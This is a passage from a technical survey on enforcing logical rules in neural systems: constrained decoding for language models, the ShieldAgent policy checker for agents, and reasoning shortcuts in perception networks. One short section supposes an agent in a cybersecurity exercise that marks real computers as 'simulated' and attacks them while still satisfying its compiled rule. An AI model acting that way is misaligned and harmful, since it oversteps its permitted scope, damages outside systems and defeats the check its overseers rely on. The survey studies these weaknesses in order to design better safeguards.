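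Correct labels can work against a wrong formula when it is used as a training penalty, but they cannot override it when it is built into a constraint layer. Bayat and colleagues built robot controllers from correctly translated instructions, and every controller satisfied its formula. If a formula were wrong, the same procedure would produce a controller that satisfied it just as reliably.

One way to catch errors is to translate the rule twice and have a program search for a case where the two translations disagree. For the stopping rule and its reversal, the program could return "red light, no pedestrian, the car drives on". Anyone who knows the traffic rules can judge that scene without reading logic. However, the search misses mistakes that both translations share, and models repeat mistakes. On the override requirement, four of the six models were wrong in all five attempts.

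People can also write test cases before the translation, including some that should break the rule. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces alongside its sentences and formulas. The tests need to cover the exceptions, because the override formula failed there. Bayat and colleagues instead use fixed grammar rules to turn each formula back into English, then ask the user to confirm it before the program builds a controller. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend checking every "if ... then" by hand and drawing the formula as a timeline for people who don't read temporal logic.

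Esterle and colleagues also tested their formulas on recordings of German and Chinese traffic, and found errors in their definitions. They note that if nearly every driver breaks a rule, it has probably been written down wrongly. Violations should be counted only over the moments when the rule applies. Violations of the rule about safe lane changes were rare when measured over the whole recording, but about one lane change in four left too little distance to the vehicle behind. The researchers want legal experts to check their analysis, because it is impossible to tell from the recordings whether drivers often break this law or the formula is stricter than the law.

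## Can compiled rules bind language models?

A program can check exactly whether a sentence contains a given phrase, so a rule about text, unlike a rule about traffic, doesn't need a perception network to interpret its terms. However, nobody can compute exactly how likely a language model is to satisfy the rule.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on all the text so far. Suppose that a sentence must end with "in the park". To condition the model on this rule, a program would choose each token in proportion to

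P(token | text so far) × P(rule | text so far, token)

The model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability that the finished sentence will satisfy the rule, which requires a sum over all possible continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 32 tokens still to write, there are about 10^150 continuations. Compiled circuits avoid such sums by splitting the symbols into groups and handling each group separately, but in a language model every token depends on all the earlier ones. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) note in *TRACE Back from the Future* that such probabilities are often provably hard even to approximate.

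### What goes wrong with masking

Most existing tools replace the second factor with a simple test. They remove ("mask") any token that no valid text can follow and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this method.

One problem is that masking distorts the text. Suppose a rule requires a sentence to end with "in the park", and after "The children are" the model gives "asleep" probability 0.9 and "playing" 0.1. Without the rule, the model would end the sentence that way once in a thousand times after "asleep" and once in five times after "playing". Conditioning on the rule raises the probability of "playing" to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.0009), or 96%. Masking leaves it at 10%, because both words still allow the required ending. The program then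 has to attach the phrase to a sentence that the model would have ended differently. One masking tool produced a sentence that ended "heavily secured.in the park".

Masking also doesn't guarantee valid text within a fixed length. A model writing JSON, a common format for structured data, can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. The mask allows each bracket because the model could still close it later.

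### Forecasting with a simpler model

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which estimates the second factor with a hidden Markov model (HMM). An HMM has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it emits a token and moves to the next state, both at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Once the current state is given, the earlier text doesn't affect what follows, so the sum over continuations is feasible to compute.

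Ctrl-G works in three steps:

1. The language model writes millions of texts, and a training program fits an HMM to them.
2. An engineer expresses the rule as a finite automaton, like the one for the traffic light, except that it reads tokens.
3. At each step of writing, the program multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the HMM's probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule.

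For the third step, the program fills in a table before writing starts. Let Bₜ(z, s) be the probability of satisfying the rule if, after t tokens, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state s. Then

Bₜ(z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) × P(x | z′) × Bₜ₊₁(z′, s′)

The sum runs over the next hidden state z′ and the next token x, and s′ is the automaton's state after reading x. At the end of the text, B is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it doesn't. The total time is proportional to the product of the length of the text, the number of connections in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states. A new rule requires a new automaton and a new table, but no further training.

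The guarantee that the text will satisfy the rule doesn't depend on the quality of the HMM. A token that rules out every valid ending gets a factor of zero, so the program never picks it. As long as the HMM gives some valid ending a nonzero probability, at least one token remains available, and the finished text must satisfy the rule. The HMM's quality does affect which valid text the program produces. If the HMM assigns the required ending a probability of 0.002 after "asleep" and 0.1 after "playing", the program picks "playing" 85% of the time instead of 96%.

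The experiments from 2024 fit this division. In CommonGen, a test that requires a model to write a sentence using three to five given words, Ctrl-G with GPT-2 Large included 100% of them, compared with 47.0% and 98.8% for two earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues also compared Ctrl-G on a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 at editing stories, where the new text had to contain certain phrases, stay within a word limit, or both. GPT-4 met these requirements in 57% of continuations and 36% of insertions into the middle of a story, while Ctrl-G always met them. However, human raters gave 8% of Ctrl-G's continuations and 21% of its insertions a score of 3 or less out of 5. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models probably follow such instructions more often, though still without a guarantee.

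A small test used 293 school mathematics problems on which the model had left some of the question's numbers out of its reasoning. Using Ctrl-G to insert them raised accuracy only from 24.9% to 28.3%. Such a rule can ensure that the numbers appear in the reasoning, but not that the model uses them sensibly.

### Better forecasts and their cost

An HMM forecasts poorly because everything it retains about the earlier text must fit in its hidden state. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, prove that the information the past can provide about the future is at most the logarithm of the number of states. For Ctrl-G's 32,768 states, that is 15 bits. In one of their examples, a standard HMM makes almost the same forecast after "they fired the coach after just one" as after "they fired the employee after just one", although "season"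 is much more likely after the first.

Their method, LTLA, estimates the current hidden state from the language model's internal representation of the text. The rest of the HMM stays fixed, so the program can still prepare the table in advance. On CommonGen, LTLA satisfied every rule. It scored 32.1 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, while a standard HMM scored 29.0. Zhang and colleagues had already reported 31.5 for Ctrl-G, so the gain over the best earlier result is small. In a separate test on toxic language, LTLA slowed text generation by 14%.

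Dang and colleagues correct the remaining distortion by having the model write several drafts at once. At regular points, the program weights each draft by how well it fits the conditioned distribution, then replaces the worse drafts with copies of the better ones. With enough drafts, the output approaches what exact conditioning would produce. They also mask any token that would leave too little room for a valid ending.

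They tested this on function calls, the short commands with which a language model operates other software, such as get_weather(location="NYC"). With 16 drafts, ordinary masking produced valid JSON calls 95.4% of the time, and the length check raised this to 100%. Even with the largest HMM, though, 71.6% of the calls were correct, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking, so more than a quarter used the wrong function or the wrong arguments. The length check, which is enough for an engineer who needs only valid calls, made writing 10% slower than with no rule at all, while the HMM made it three to ten times slower.

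*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G earlier, during reinforcement learning, to steer which lines of reasoning a model tries out.

### Nested rules and diffusion models

A full grammar for JSON or a programming language has to match brackets nested to arbitrary depth, which a finite automaton can't do. A pushdown automaton can, because it records each open bracket on a stack. An engineer could imitate the stack with ordinary states up to a fixed depth, but the number of states grows exponentially with that depth.

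Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) avoid this growth in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*. For the stack to be empty after n tokens, its top item must disappear after some number u of tokens, and the remaining items over the other n − u. A program can therefore calculate the probabilities for single items and combine them, all in polynomial time. The results matched brute-force counting exactly, but the comparison covered only random HMMs with two hidden states and texts of up to ten tokens. Real language models complicate this because their tokens often split or merge the symbols that a grammar treats as units.

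Diffusion language models instead start with a row of blanks and fill in many positions at each step, choosing each token independently of the others. Tokens that are each allowed can therefore break a rule together. If "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, for example, separate choices can produce "..". But independence also allows exact conditioning on an automaton. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) does this at every step, so the final text always satisfies the rule. Each step is exact, but the distribution of finished texts is still an approximation.

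Their experiments with Dream-7B, a diffusion model, included rules that settle very different amounts of the answer:

| Task | What the rule requires | Valid without the rule | Correct without the rule | Correct with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number) | correct arithmetic that ends at the target | 53.6% | 53.6% | 100% |
| 4×4 Sudoku | the grid format and the given digits | 38.0% | 36.4% | 92.4% |
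| Function calls in JSON | existing functions and arguments of the right type | 86.7% | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Database queries | correct grammar and existing table and column names | 72.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Mathematics word problems | formulas only between special markers | 80.2% | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The Countdown rule fully defines a correct answer, so any text that satisfies it is a solution. The Sudoku rule leaves out the row and column conditions, which would need an exponentially larger automaton, but Dream-7B can mostly solve these small puzzles once its output has the right format. For word problems, the rule controls only where formulas go, and accuracy barely changes.

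*CircuitSynth* shows a similar gap. It applies its rules to a plan and then has a language model write the text. All of its plans were valid, but 1% to 3% of the facts in the finished texts did not match the plan, even though the program also masked tokens incompatible with the plan.

### When a classifier replaces the rule

Nobody has a logical definition of toxic language. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snide although no single word in it is. Researchers therefore train a classifier on texts that people or other software have rated, and use its score in place of a definition. Compiling such a classifier is rarely practical, since compiling even a single artificial neuron is NP-hard.

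TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, uses a classifier simple enough to combine with an HMM. The classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and scores a text by multiplying its tokens' weights. TRACE can then fill in the same kind of table as Ctrl-G, with weights in place of the automaton. Fitting the weights for a new property takes about ten seconds. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 25.4% of 10,000 test prompts. TRACE reduced this to 1.6% and made generation about 10% slower.

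The drawback of this simplicity is that word order has no effect on the score, so "the man bit the dog" and "the dog bit the man" always get the same result. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers match the toxicity ratings more closely, but TRACE still outperformed several methods that use such classifiers. They attribute this to TRACE's exact calculation over the HMM's forecasts.

Ahmed and colleagues keep the neural classifier and approximate its behaviour. For each candidate token, their program drafts a continuation, measures how small changes to that draft would change the classifier's score, and uses a circuit to average the effect over similar continuations. With a small Llama model, the rate of toxic output fell from 37.25% to 0.25%. But the same classifier both steered the model and scored the results, so the figure mainly measures how well the text satisfies the classifier.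 An insult that the classifier misses would get past the steering and be counted as non-toxic. When the researchers used the method to maximise toxicity instead, the rate rose to 93.75%.

### Checking an agent's actions against a policy

Many language models now act as agents that browse websites, change files and send messages. Companies already have written policies for such work, and *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) tries to turn them into circuits. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, extracts rules from the policies, translates them into temporal logic, then rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates. People can review the result. The system groups the rules by the action they concern, so that a request to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion.

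Before the agent acts, language models and other tools decide whether each of the relevant symbols is true, for instance whether the user has given consent. A program checks the rules against these values and calculates a probability from the rules' weights:

P(world) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

The system allows an action if taking it is probable enough compared with not taking it. The rules' weights come from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. Chen and colleagues weighted the rules instead of making them absolute because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and strictly enforcing all of them would block too many harmless actions.

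This design gives up the guarantee. Suppose deleting a file breaks a consent rule of weight 2 but satisfies an instruction-following rule of weight 3, which doing nothing would break. Deleting the file then has probability e³ / (e³ + e²), or 73%, so the system allows the deletion if it only requires acting to be more probable than not acting.

In tests on about 3,000 recorded runs of web agents, some of them under attack, ShieldAgent classified roughly 91% correctly. GPT-4o managed about 75% with the whole policy in its prompt. ShieldAgent wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. If safe and unsafe runs were equally common, it would have missed about 13% of the unsafe ones. It identified 90.1% of the violated rules, and each check took more than 30 seconds.

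Chen and colleagues also had ShieldAgent monitor an agent and give it feedback as it worked. Among the tasks that the agent completed on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share that complied with the policy more than doubled, from 22.8% to 50.7%, but about half still broke a rule. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in extracting rules and judging symbols, but the accuracy of the whole system would still depend on those judgements, even if the logic that follows them is exact.

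### Rules about what lies behind the text

An automaton can guarantee that an agent calls only approved functions, with arguments in the right format. Dang and Ermon warn that a call can meet these requirements and still be malicious. Whether the call does harm may depend on facts that don't appear in its text, such as whether the computer at a given address is part of a test or belongs to a stranger.

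Suppose an agent takes a cybersecurity test, and its instructions describe every computer it can reach as simulated. If someone has connected the test to the internet by mistake, the agent may find real systems and break into them as if they were part of the exercise.

The rule "attack a system only if it is simulated" would be easy to compile, but something has to decide whether the symbol "simulated" is true of each system. If the agent's own language model decides, it can mark real systems as simulated, and the agent can then attack them without breaking the compiled rule.

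A rule about the text of the calls does not need this judgement. It can permit connections only to listed addresses, whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. Such a rule protects outside systems only if the list is correct and every connection passes through the check, including those made by programs that the agent writes and runs.

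## Can a system obey a rule while misreading its terms?

An agent that labels one real computer as simulated is wrong about that computer. A perception network can make a broader error by learning the wrong meaning for a symbol and applying it consistently. The system may still choose the right action and satisfy the rule in every scene, in which case testing its actions and logic won't reveal the error.

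The usual way of training makes this possible. Engineers often label only the action, because recording whether a driver stopped is much cheaper than paying people to mark every pedestrian and red light in the images. The network then has to learn the symbols P (pedestrian) and R (red light) from the action labels and the rule. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023), most researchers expected the rule to produce good symbols and regarded any failures as artifacts of training.

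Suppose a car trains on scenes labelled "stop" or "go", with the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network could learn to set its "red light" symbol to true for both pedestrians and red lights, and never set its "pedestrian" symbol to true. The car would then take the right action in every scene, and its symbols would always satisfy the rule. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a reasoning shortcut, which they define as the network using symbols that fit the training labels as well as any could but do not match the facts. Longer training does not push the network away from a shortcut, because the loss is already at its minimum.

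The same paper describes what can happen if someone reuses the network in a self-driving ambulance. The new rule lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the network sets R to true and P to false, so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. The network's logic is correct and the new rule is sensible, but the rule depends on telling pedestrians from red lights, which the network never learned to do.

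### Counting the shortcuts

A theorem in the 2023 paper counts shortcuts by going through every way of assigning readings to true situations and keeping the ones that give the right labels. For the car, there are four true situations:

| True situation | Label | Readings that give this label |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | go | clear road |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
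| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Pedestrian and red light | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

The clear road has one possible reading and each of the other situations has three, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings fit every label. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

Only some of the shortcuts endanger people in front of the ambulance. The ambulance stops for every pedestrian if the network labels each of the two situations with a pedestrian as either "pedestrian only" or "both". Each of these situations then has two possible labels and the red light alone has three, which gives 12 mappings. With the other 15, the ambulance drives at a pedestrian in at least one situation.

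The number of shortcuts grows very quickly with the number of hazards. If M combinations of symbols lead to the same label, they multiply the count by M^M, as Marconato and colleagues note in their 2026 overview. With a third hazard, seven combinations mean "stop", and 7^7 is 823,543. These counts assume that the network always assigns the same reading to a given situation. A network can also divide its probability between several readings that lead to the same label, so the number of shortcuts is infinite.

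The one-way rule, "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", allows even more mappings: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. It permits a car to stop on a clear road, so a scene labelled "stop" can have any of the four readings. One of these mappings maps every scene to a clear road.

### Why more data does not settle the meaning

Training compares the system's final labels with the correct ones. Marconato and colleagues prove that a system fits the data perfectly if and only if its labels match the true labels on essentially every input. If two readings lead to the same label, the network can swap them without affecting the fit. The labels then cannot determine the correct symbols, even with infinite data, a problem researchers call non-identifiability.

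Each additional scene for the car would be another instance of one of the four situations, which all 27 mappings already label correctly. If a network instead makes an ordinary recognition error, such as missing some red lights in fog, the car will stop or go at the wrong times, and more labelled scenes in fog can correct the error.

More data does help if some combinations of symbols were missing. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduce rsbench, a set of test tasks with a program that counts shortcuts before any training takes place. In one task, the label tells whether three bits are all 1. With a single training example, 48 or 336 mappings fit, depending on the example's label. With all combinations in the training data, 6 still fit. When the label instead tells whether the number of 1s is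 odd, full data reduces the count from 192 to 24. (The program considers a narrower class of mappings than the count of 27 does, so the numbers are not comparable.)

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) gives an example with handwritten digits. If the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, a network can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It will get every label right, including for pairs it has never seen, but it will misread every digit except 0 and 1.

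Enforcing the rule a different way doesn't remove the problem. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) notes that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer has the same effect on the network as the semantic loss, so both allow the same shortcuts. Fuzzy versions of a rule usually preserve them too.

The theorem assumes that the network can learn any mapping from images to symbols, and it doesn't predict which of the 27 mappings training will find. Real networks learn some mappings more easily than others, so a network could still learn the intended one.

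### When labels are enough to learn the symbols

In some tasks, only the intended mapping from images to symbols fits the labels. A system that uses the semantic loss or DeepProbLog and fits those labels perfectly must then have the right symbols. This follows from a theorem in the 2026 overview that assumes each image determines its symbols and the symbols determine the label.

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, treat the question as a puzzle. They assume that the network already sorts its inputs into the right groups, for example because of earlier training on similar images, and only has to find the right name for each group. Each training example is a clue about the names. They prove that the labels are enough to learn the symbols if and only if the puzzle has a single solution. When it does, halving the permitted error requires only a fixed number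 of additional examples.

For the car, this assumption excludes many shortcuts but not all. A network that keeps the four situations apart must still name the three "stop" situations, and it can do so in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. He and Li also bound the error for puzzles with several solutions. With unlimited data, the expected share of wrong symbols is at most

d / L

where L is the number of groups and d is the number of groups that do not have the same name in every solution. Here the bound is 3/4, which a network reaches if it rotates the three names and all four situations are equally common.

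*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a puzzle to show that the bound can be useless. A network has to learn the digits 0 to 3 knowing only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one assignments fit, and no digit has the same name in all eight, so the bound is 100%.

In ordinary addition, learning to get the sums right can ensure that a system also reads the digits correctly. Marconato and colleagues describe a result by Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth for tasks in which one network reads each part of the input separately. The result requires each symbol, when paired with itself, to give a different label. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. The error on the digits is then at most proportional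 to the square root of the error on the sums, so it falls to zero as the sums become correct. The result does not cover the car, which has to find two kinds of object in one image.

No such bound exists in general. In *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) measure how informative a rule is by the average number of symbol combinations that a label excludes. For the car, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so the average is two if both labels are equally common. The maximum is three, reached when every label leaves only one possible combination. Whenever the average is below the maximum, a network can have no error on the labels and unlimited error on the symbols.

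An "unlimited" error is less serious than it sounds, because the error here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct symbols, which is infinite when that probability is zero. The theorem also proves only that such a network exists. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the risk of shortcuts fell as the rules became more complex.

### Satisfying the rule by no longer detecting red lights

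In the examples so far, labels forced the car to take the right action. Engineers also apply rules to scenes without labels, where the network can satisfy the one-way rule (P ∨ R) → S without stopping, by predicting that P and R are both false. As the gradient of the stopping circuit showed, the semantic loss raises the predicted probability of stopping but also lowers the predicted probability that the light is red.

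Which push is stronger depends on the policy. A network with sigmoid outputs adjusts the number that goes into the sigmoid, and the gradient for that number is the derivative for the probability p multiplied by p(1 − p). With a red light at 0.9 and a pedestrian at 0.2, as in the original example, the two pushes are:

| Policy's probability of stopping | Push towards stopping | Push against the red light |
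|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The penalty mostly improves the car's driving if the car already tends to stop at red lights. But when the car almost never stops, and its policy therefore most needs correcting, the penalty mostly makes the network less sensitive to red lights.

Labels can make this worse if they come from drivers who sometimes ran red lights. When a driver ran the light, the label is "go", so the network can satisfy both the label and the rule only by setting R to false. It could learn that R means "a red light at which drivers stop".

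Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this kind of failure with handwritten digits. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and gave the systems a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees, it is a 6. A system can follow the rule as intended, by recognising the rotated image as a 9 and concluding that the original is a 6. It can also make sure that a rotated image never counts as a 9. The table gives averages over ten runs for images of sixes:

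| System | Rotated image not read as 9 | Original read as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7% | 92.3% |

The network with the semantic loss obeyed the rule perfectly but recognised none of the sixes. It was also less accurate over all digits than the network without the rule (76.1% against 88.4%), perhaps because it had stopped recognising real nines. The two systems that did learn to recognise sixes did worse on another set of handwritten digits, where DeepStochLog recognised 56.6% of the sixes and Takemura and Inoue's method 42.4%.

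An engineer can block this route by freezing the perception network beforehand, as the developers of the probabilistic shields did.

### How often shortcuts occur

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested how often training ends in a shortcut when the data contain every combination of symbols. The two tasks were adding two handwritten digits and deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. For each task and method, they repeated training from different random starting points until they had 30 models that fit the labels almost perfectly. Every model learned a shortcut on the bit task. On the addition task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the models trained with the semantic loss and 100% of the Logic Tensor Networks did.

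These networks received both digits together, so they could read a 3 and a 1 as a 2 and a 2. When the researchers made them process each digit separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks.

Separate processing was not enough when the training data had gaps. In another version of the addition task, only 16 of the 100 possible pairs appeared in training, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A network can then confuse even digits with odd ones and still get the sums right, since 4 + 8 and 3 + 9 are both 12. With the semantic loss, the network got almost every sum right but misread nearly every digit, with F1 scores of 99.3 out of 100 for the sums and 0.2 for the digits.

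The result was less extreme on real driving scenes. BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images with labels for four actions (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right) and for 21 symbols such as "red light" and "road clear". Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog using only the action labels. It scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the symbols. For some actions, it gave every scene the same set of symbols, whatever the real reason for the action.

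The symbol score is low partly because the images are hard to recognize. Even when the network also trained on the symbol labels, its symbol score was only 60.5. The difference of about 21 points between the two networks is a better measure of how much the missing labels lowered the score. With those labels, the action score fell to 68.2, so a developer who compared the networks by their actions would choose the one with the lower symbol score.

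The rsbench experiments covered more types of model, with ten random starting points each. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two systems with built-in rules:

| Task | DeepProbLog, labels | DeepProbLog, symbols | Logic Tensor Networks, labels | Logic Tensor Networks, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of even or odd digits | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
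| Synthetic driving scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

A third type of model, which received labels for a small fraction of the symbols, had the highest symbol scores on all three tasks, but none exceeded 0.61.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the ambulance example in synthetic driving scenes, which they had built so that they could change the rules after training. The new rules let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency, while the perception network stayed the same. DeepProbLog's score for the actions fell from 0.80 to 0.62, and that of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 0.82 to 0.72. An ordinary neural network fell from 0.93 to 0.47, but it has no explicit rule to replace. The scores cover all four actions, so they do not measure how often an ambulance would have driven at a pedestrian.

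The researchers chose most of these tasks because they allow shortcuts. The results are good evidence that training often finds a shortcut when one exists, but they don't measure how many practical systems have one. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to estimate.

### When the meaning of a symbol matters for safety

Marconato and colleagues also write that these systems remain usable despite shortcuts. A shortcut does not change the accuracy of the labels, and a constraint layer still excludes every output that breaks the rule. If people need only the right action, a car that stops for pedestrians protects them just as well even if it represents them with the symbol "red light".

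This reply is correct as long as the car meets the same situations as in training and follows the same rule. The first condition can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose pedestrians appeared in the training scenes only at red lights. The labels then allow the network to give a pedestrian on a road without a red light any of the four readings. This means 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 mappings fit the data. In nine of them, a lone pedestrian counts as a clear road, so the car would drive on while its symbols satisfied the original rule. Training may not produce one of these nine mappings, but neither the labels nor the rule prevents it. People write rules into such systems largely to cover situations missing from the examples, and in those situations a shortcut can make the rule ineffective.

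The second condition fails whenever a later rule treats two hazards differently. Traffic law has many such distinctions. In much of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but must let pedestrians cross first. Training labels that include such turns help the network distinguish P from R. The danger is greatest when the distinction becomes relevant only after training, because of a new law, a move to another country or a new use for the vehicle. Marconato and colleagues add that a shortcut can affect later learning. If the car later learns to stop at stop signs, the network may classify them as red lights too.

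A shield often reuses symbols from a network trained for another purpose and applies its own rules to them. If the network learned those symbols from labels for the symbols themselves, the shield has a sound basis. If it learned them only from actions, a shield enforcing "accelerate unless there is a pedestrian" may fail to block acceleration when a pedestrian appears, even though the same network previously supported perfect stopping decisions.

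Shortcuts also mislead the people who check a system. After stopping for a pedestrian, the car would report a red light as the reason, so an investigator would look for a fault in the wrong place. The car would also pass a formal check that it stops whenever P is true, but only because P is never true.

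## Can misread terms be detected or prevented?

Engineers can look for reasoning shortcuts before training, because which mappings fit the labels depends only on the rule and the situations in the training data. For the car that stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light, each of the four true situations can receive any of four readings. That gives 4^4 = 256 candidate mappings, of which only 27 fit the labels. A third hazard raises the number of candidates to 8^8, or about 17 million, which is too many to check by hand.

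### Searching for shortcuts before training

Takemura and colleagues express the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values for a set of unknowns that meet certain conditions. For the car, the unknowns are the readings of the four situations. Each reading must give the right label, and the solution must differ from the intended mapping. Any solution is therefore a shortcut, such as the one that swaps pedestrians and red lights. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the task has no shortcuts.

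Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single shortcut is easy to check and proves that the task is not free of them, but proving that there are none requires ruling out every mapping other than the intended one. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like weighted model counting. Choosing the smallest set of extra facts that removes them all, from a given list of candidates, is NP-hard.

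A quick test is to swap two names at a time and check whether the labels still fit the rules. Any swap that fits shows that the terms can be misread, but they can still be misread if none fits. Suppose a network has to label three kinds of image 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that the second number follows the first and the third follows the second, with 0 coming after 2. No swap satisfies these rules, but the network can still label the images 1, 2, 0 or 2, 0, 1.

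Takemura and colleagues also tested a greedy repair on eight benchmark domains. The program finds a shortcut, picks one network output whose meaning is wrong under that shortcut, fixes that output to its correct meaning and searches again. This removed every shortcut in six domains. The four tasks with digits needed only one or two fixed outputs. On BDD-OIA, the dataset of dashcam images, the program fixed all 21 outputs, which amounted to specifying the meaning of every symbol.

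On the synthetic driving scenes, at least 10,000 shortcuts remained, and neither greedy nor random choices removed them within 100 rounds. This is puzzling because each round fixes a new output and there are only 21 outputs. The cause may be how the researchers encoded the task. The searches took about half a second or less. For the driving tasks and the shape puzzles, the researchers used only two to eight made-up samples, so real training data might exclude some of the shortcuts they found.

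### Checking a trained network

If people have labelled the symbols in a test set, they can compare those labels with the network's readings. One summary measure is collapse, the share of symbol combinations that the network never uses. A car that reads every hazard as a red light uses two of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light, so its collapse is 0.5. Collapse can't reveal a swap, because a car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians still uses all four combinations and has a collapse of zero.

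Without symbol labels, an engineer can train several networks that all get the actions right and compare the symbols they assign to the same scenes. If the networks disagree about a symbol, the training data left its meaning open. Agreement is weaker evidence that they learned the intended meaning, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### What each remedy changes

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues published the first systematic study of remedies and concluded that shortcuts are difficult to deal with. In a 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues still list finding an effective remedy that doesn't require heavy annotation as an open problem. They trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the loss and the range of mappings the network can learn. Each remedy changes at least one of these.

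The table shows some remedies applied to the car. Its last column gives the number of mappings that would make the self-driving ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, drive at a pedestrian.

| Remedy | Extra labelling | Mappings left | Dangerous for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 27 | 15 |
| Labels for red lights | one per scene | 4 | 2 |
| Labels for pedestrians | one per scene | 4 | 0 |
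| The ambulance's rule as a second task | one more action per scene | 4 | 0 |
| Reconstruction of the scene | none | 6 | 4 |
| A separate network for each symbol | the location of each object | 1 | 0 |

With pedestrian labels, the network has to set P correctly in every situation. A lone red light has one possible reading, while each situation with a pedestrian has two, because R can be true or false. This leaves 1 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 mappings. Labelling red lights also leaves four, but in two of them the network misses a pedestrian crossing at a red light. The number of remaining shortcuts is therefore a poor measure of safety. An engineer with a small budget should first label the symbols that later rules are likely to depend on.

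Symbol labels are the most direct remedy, but they have to cover enough combinations of symbols, because a flexible network can fit the labels it receives and still misread combinations that nobody annotated. BDD-OIA's 21 true-or-false symbols have about two million combinations, though many never occur on a road.

Training on a second task can replace symbol labels, but only if the two tasks together rule out every misreading. In an emergency, the ambulance should stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so labels for its actions show whether there is one. Marconato and colleagues describe a network that reads digits one at a time and trains on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If it also learns which digit is larger, it can still read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. They write that labels for the product leave only the correct reading, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product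 right. Labels for the sum, the product and the larger digit together do leave only the correct reading. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the original two sums also does, and needs no new kind of label.

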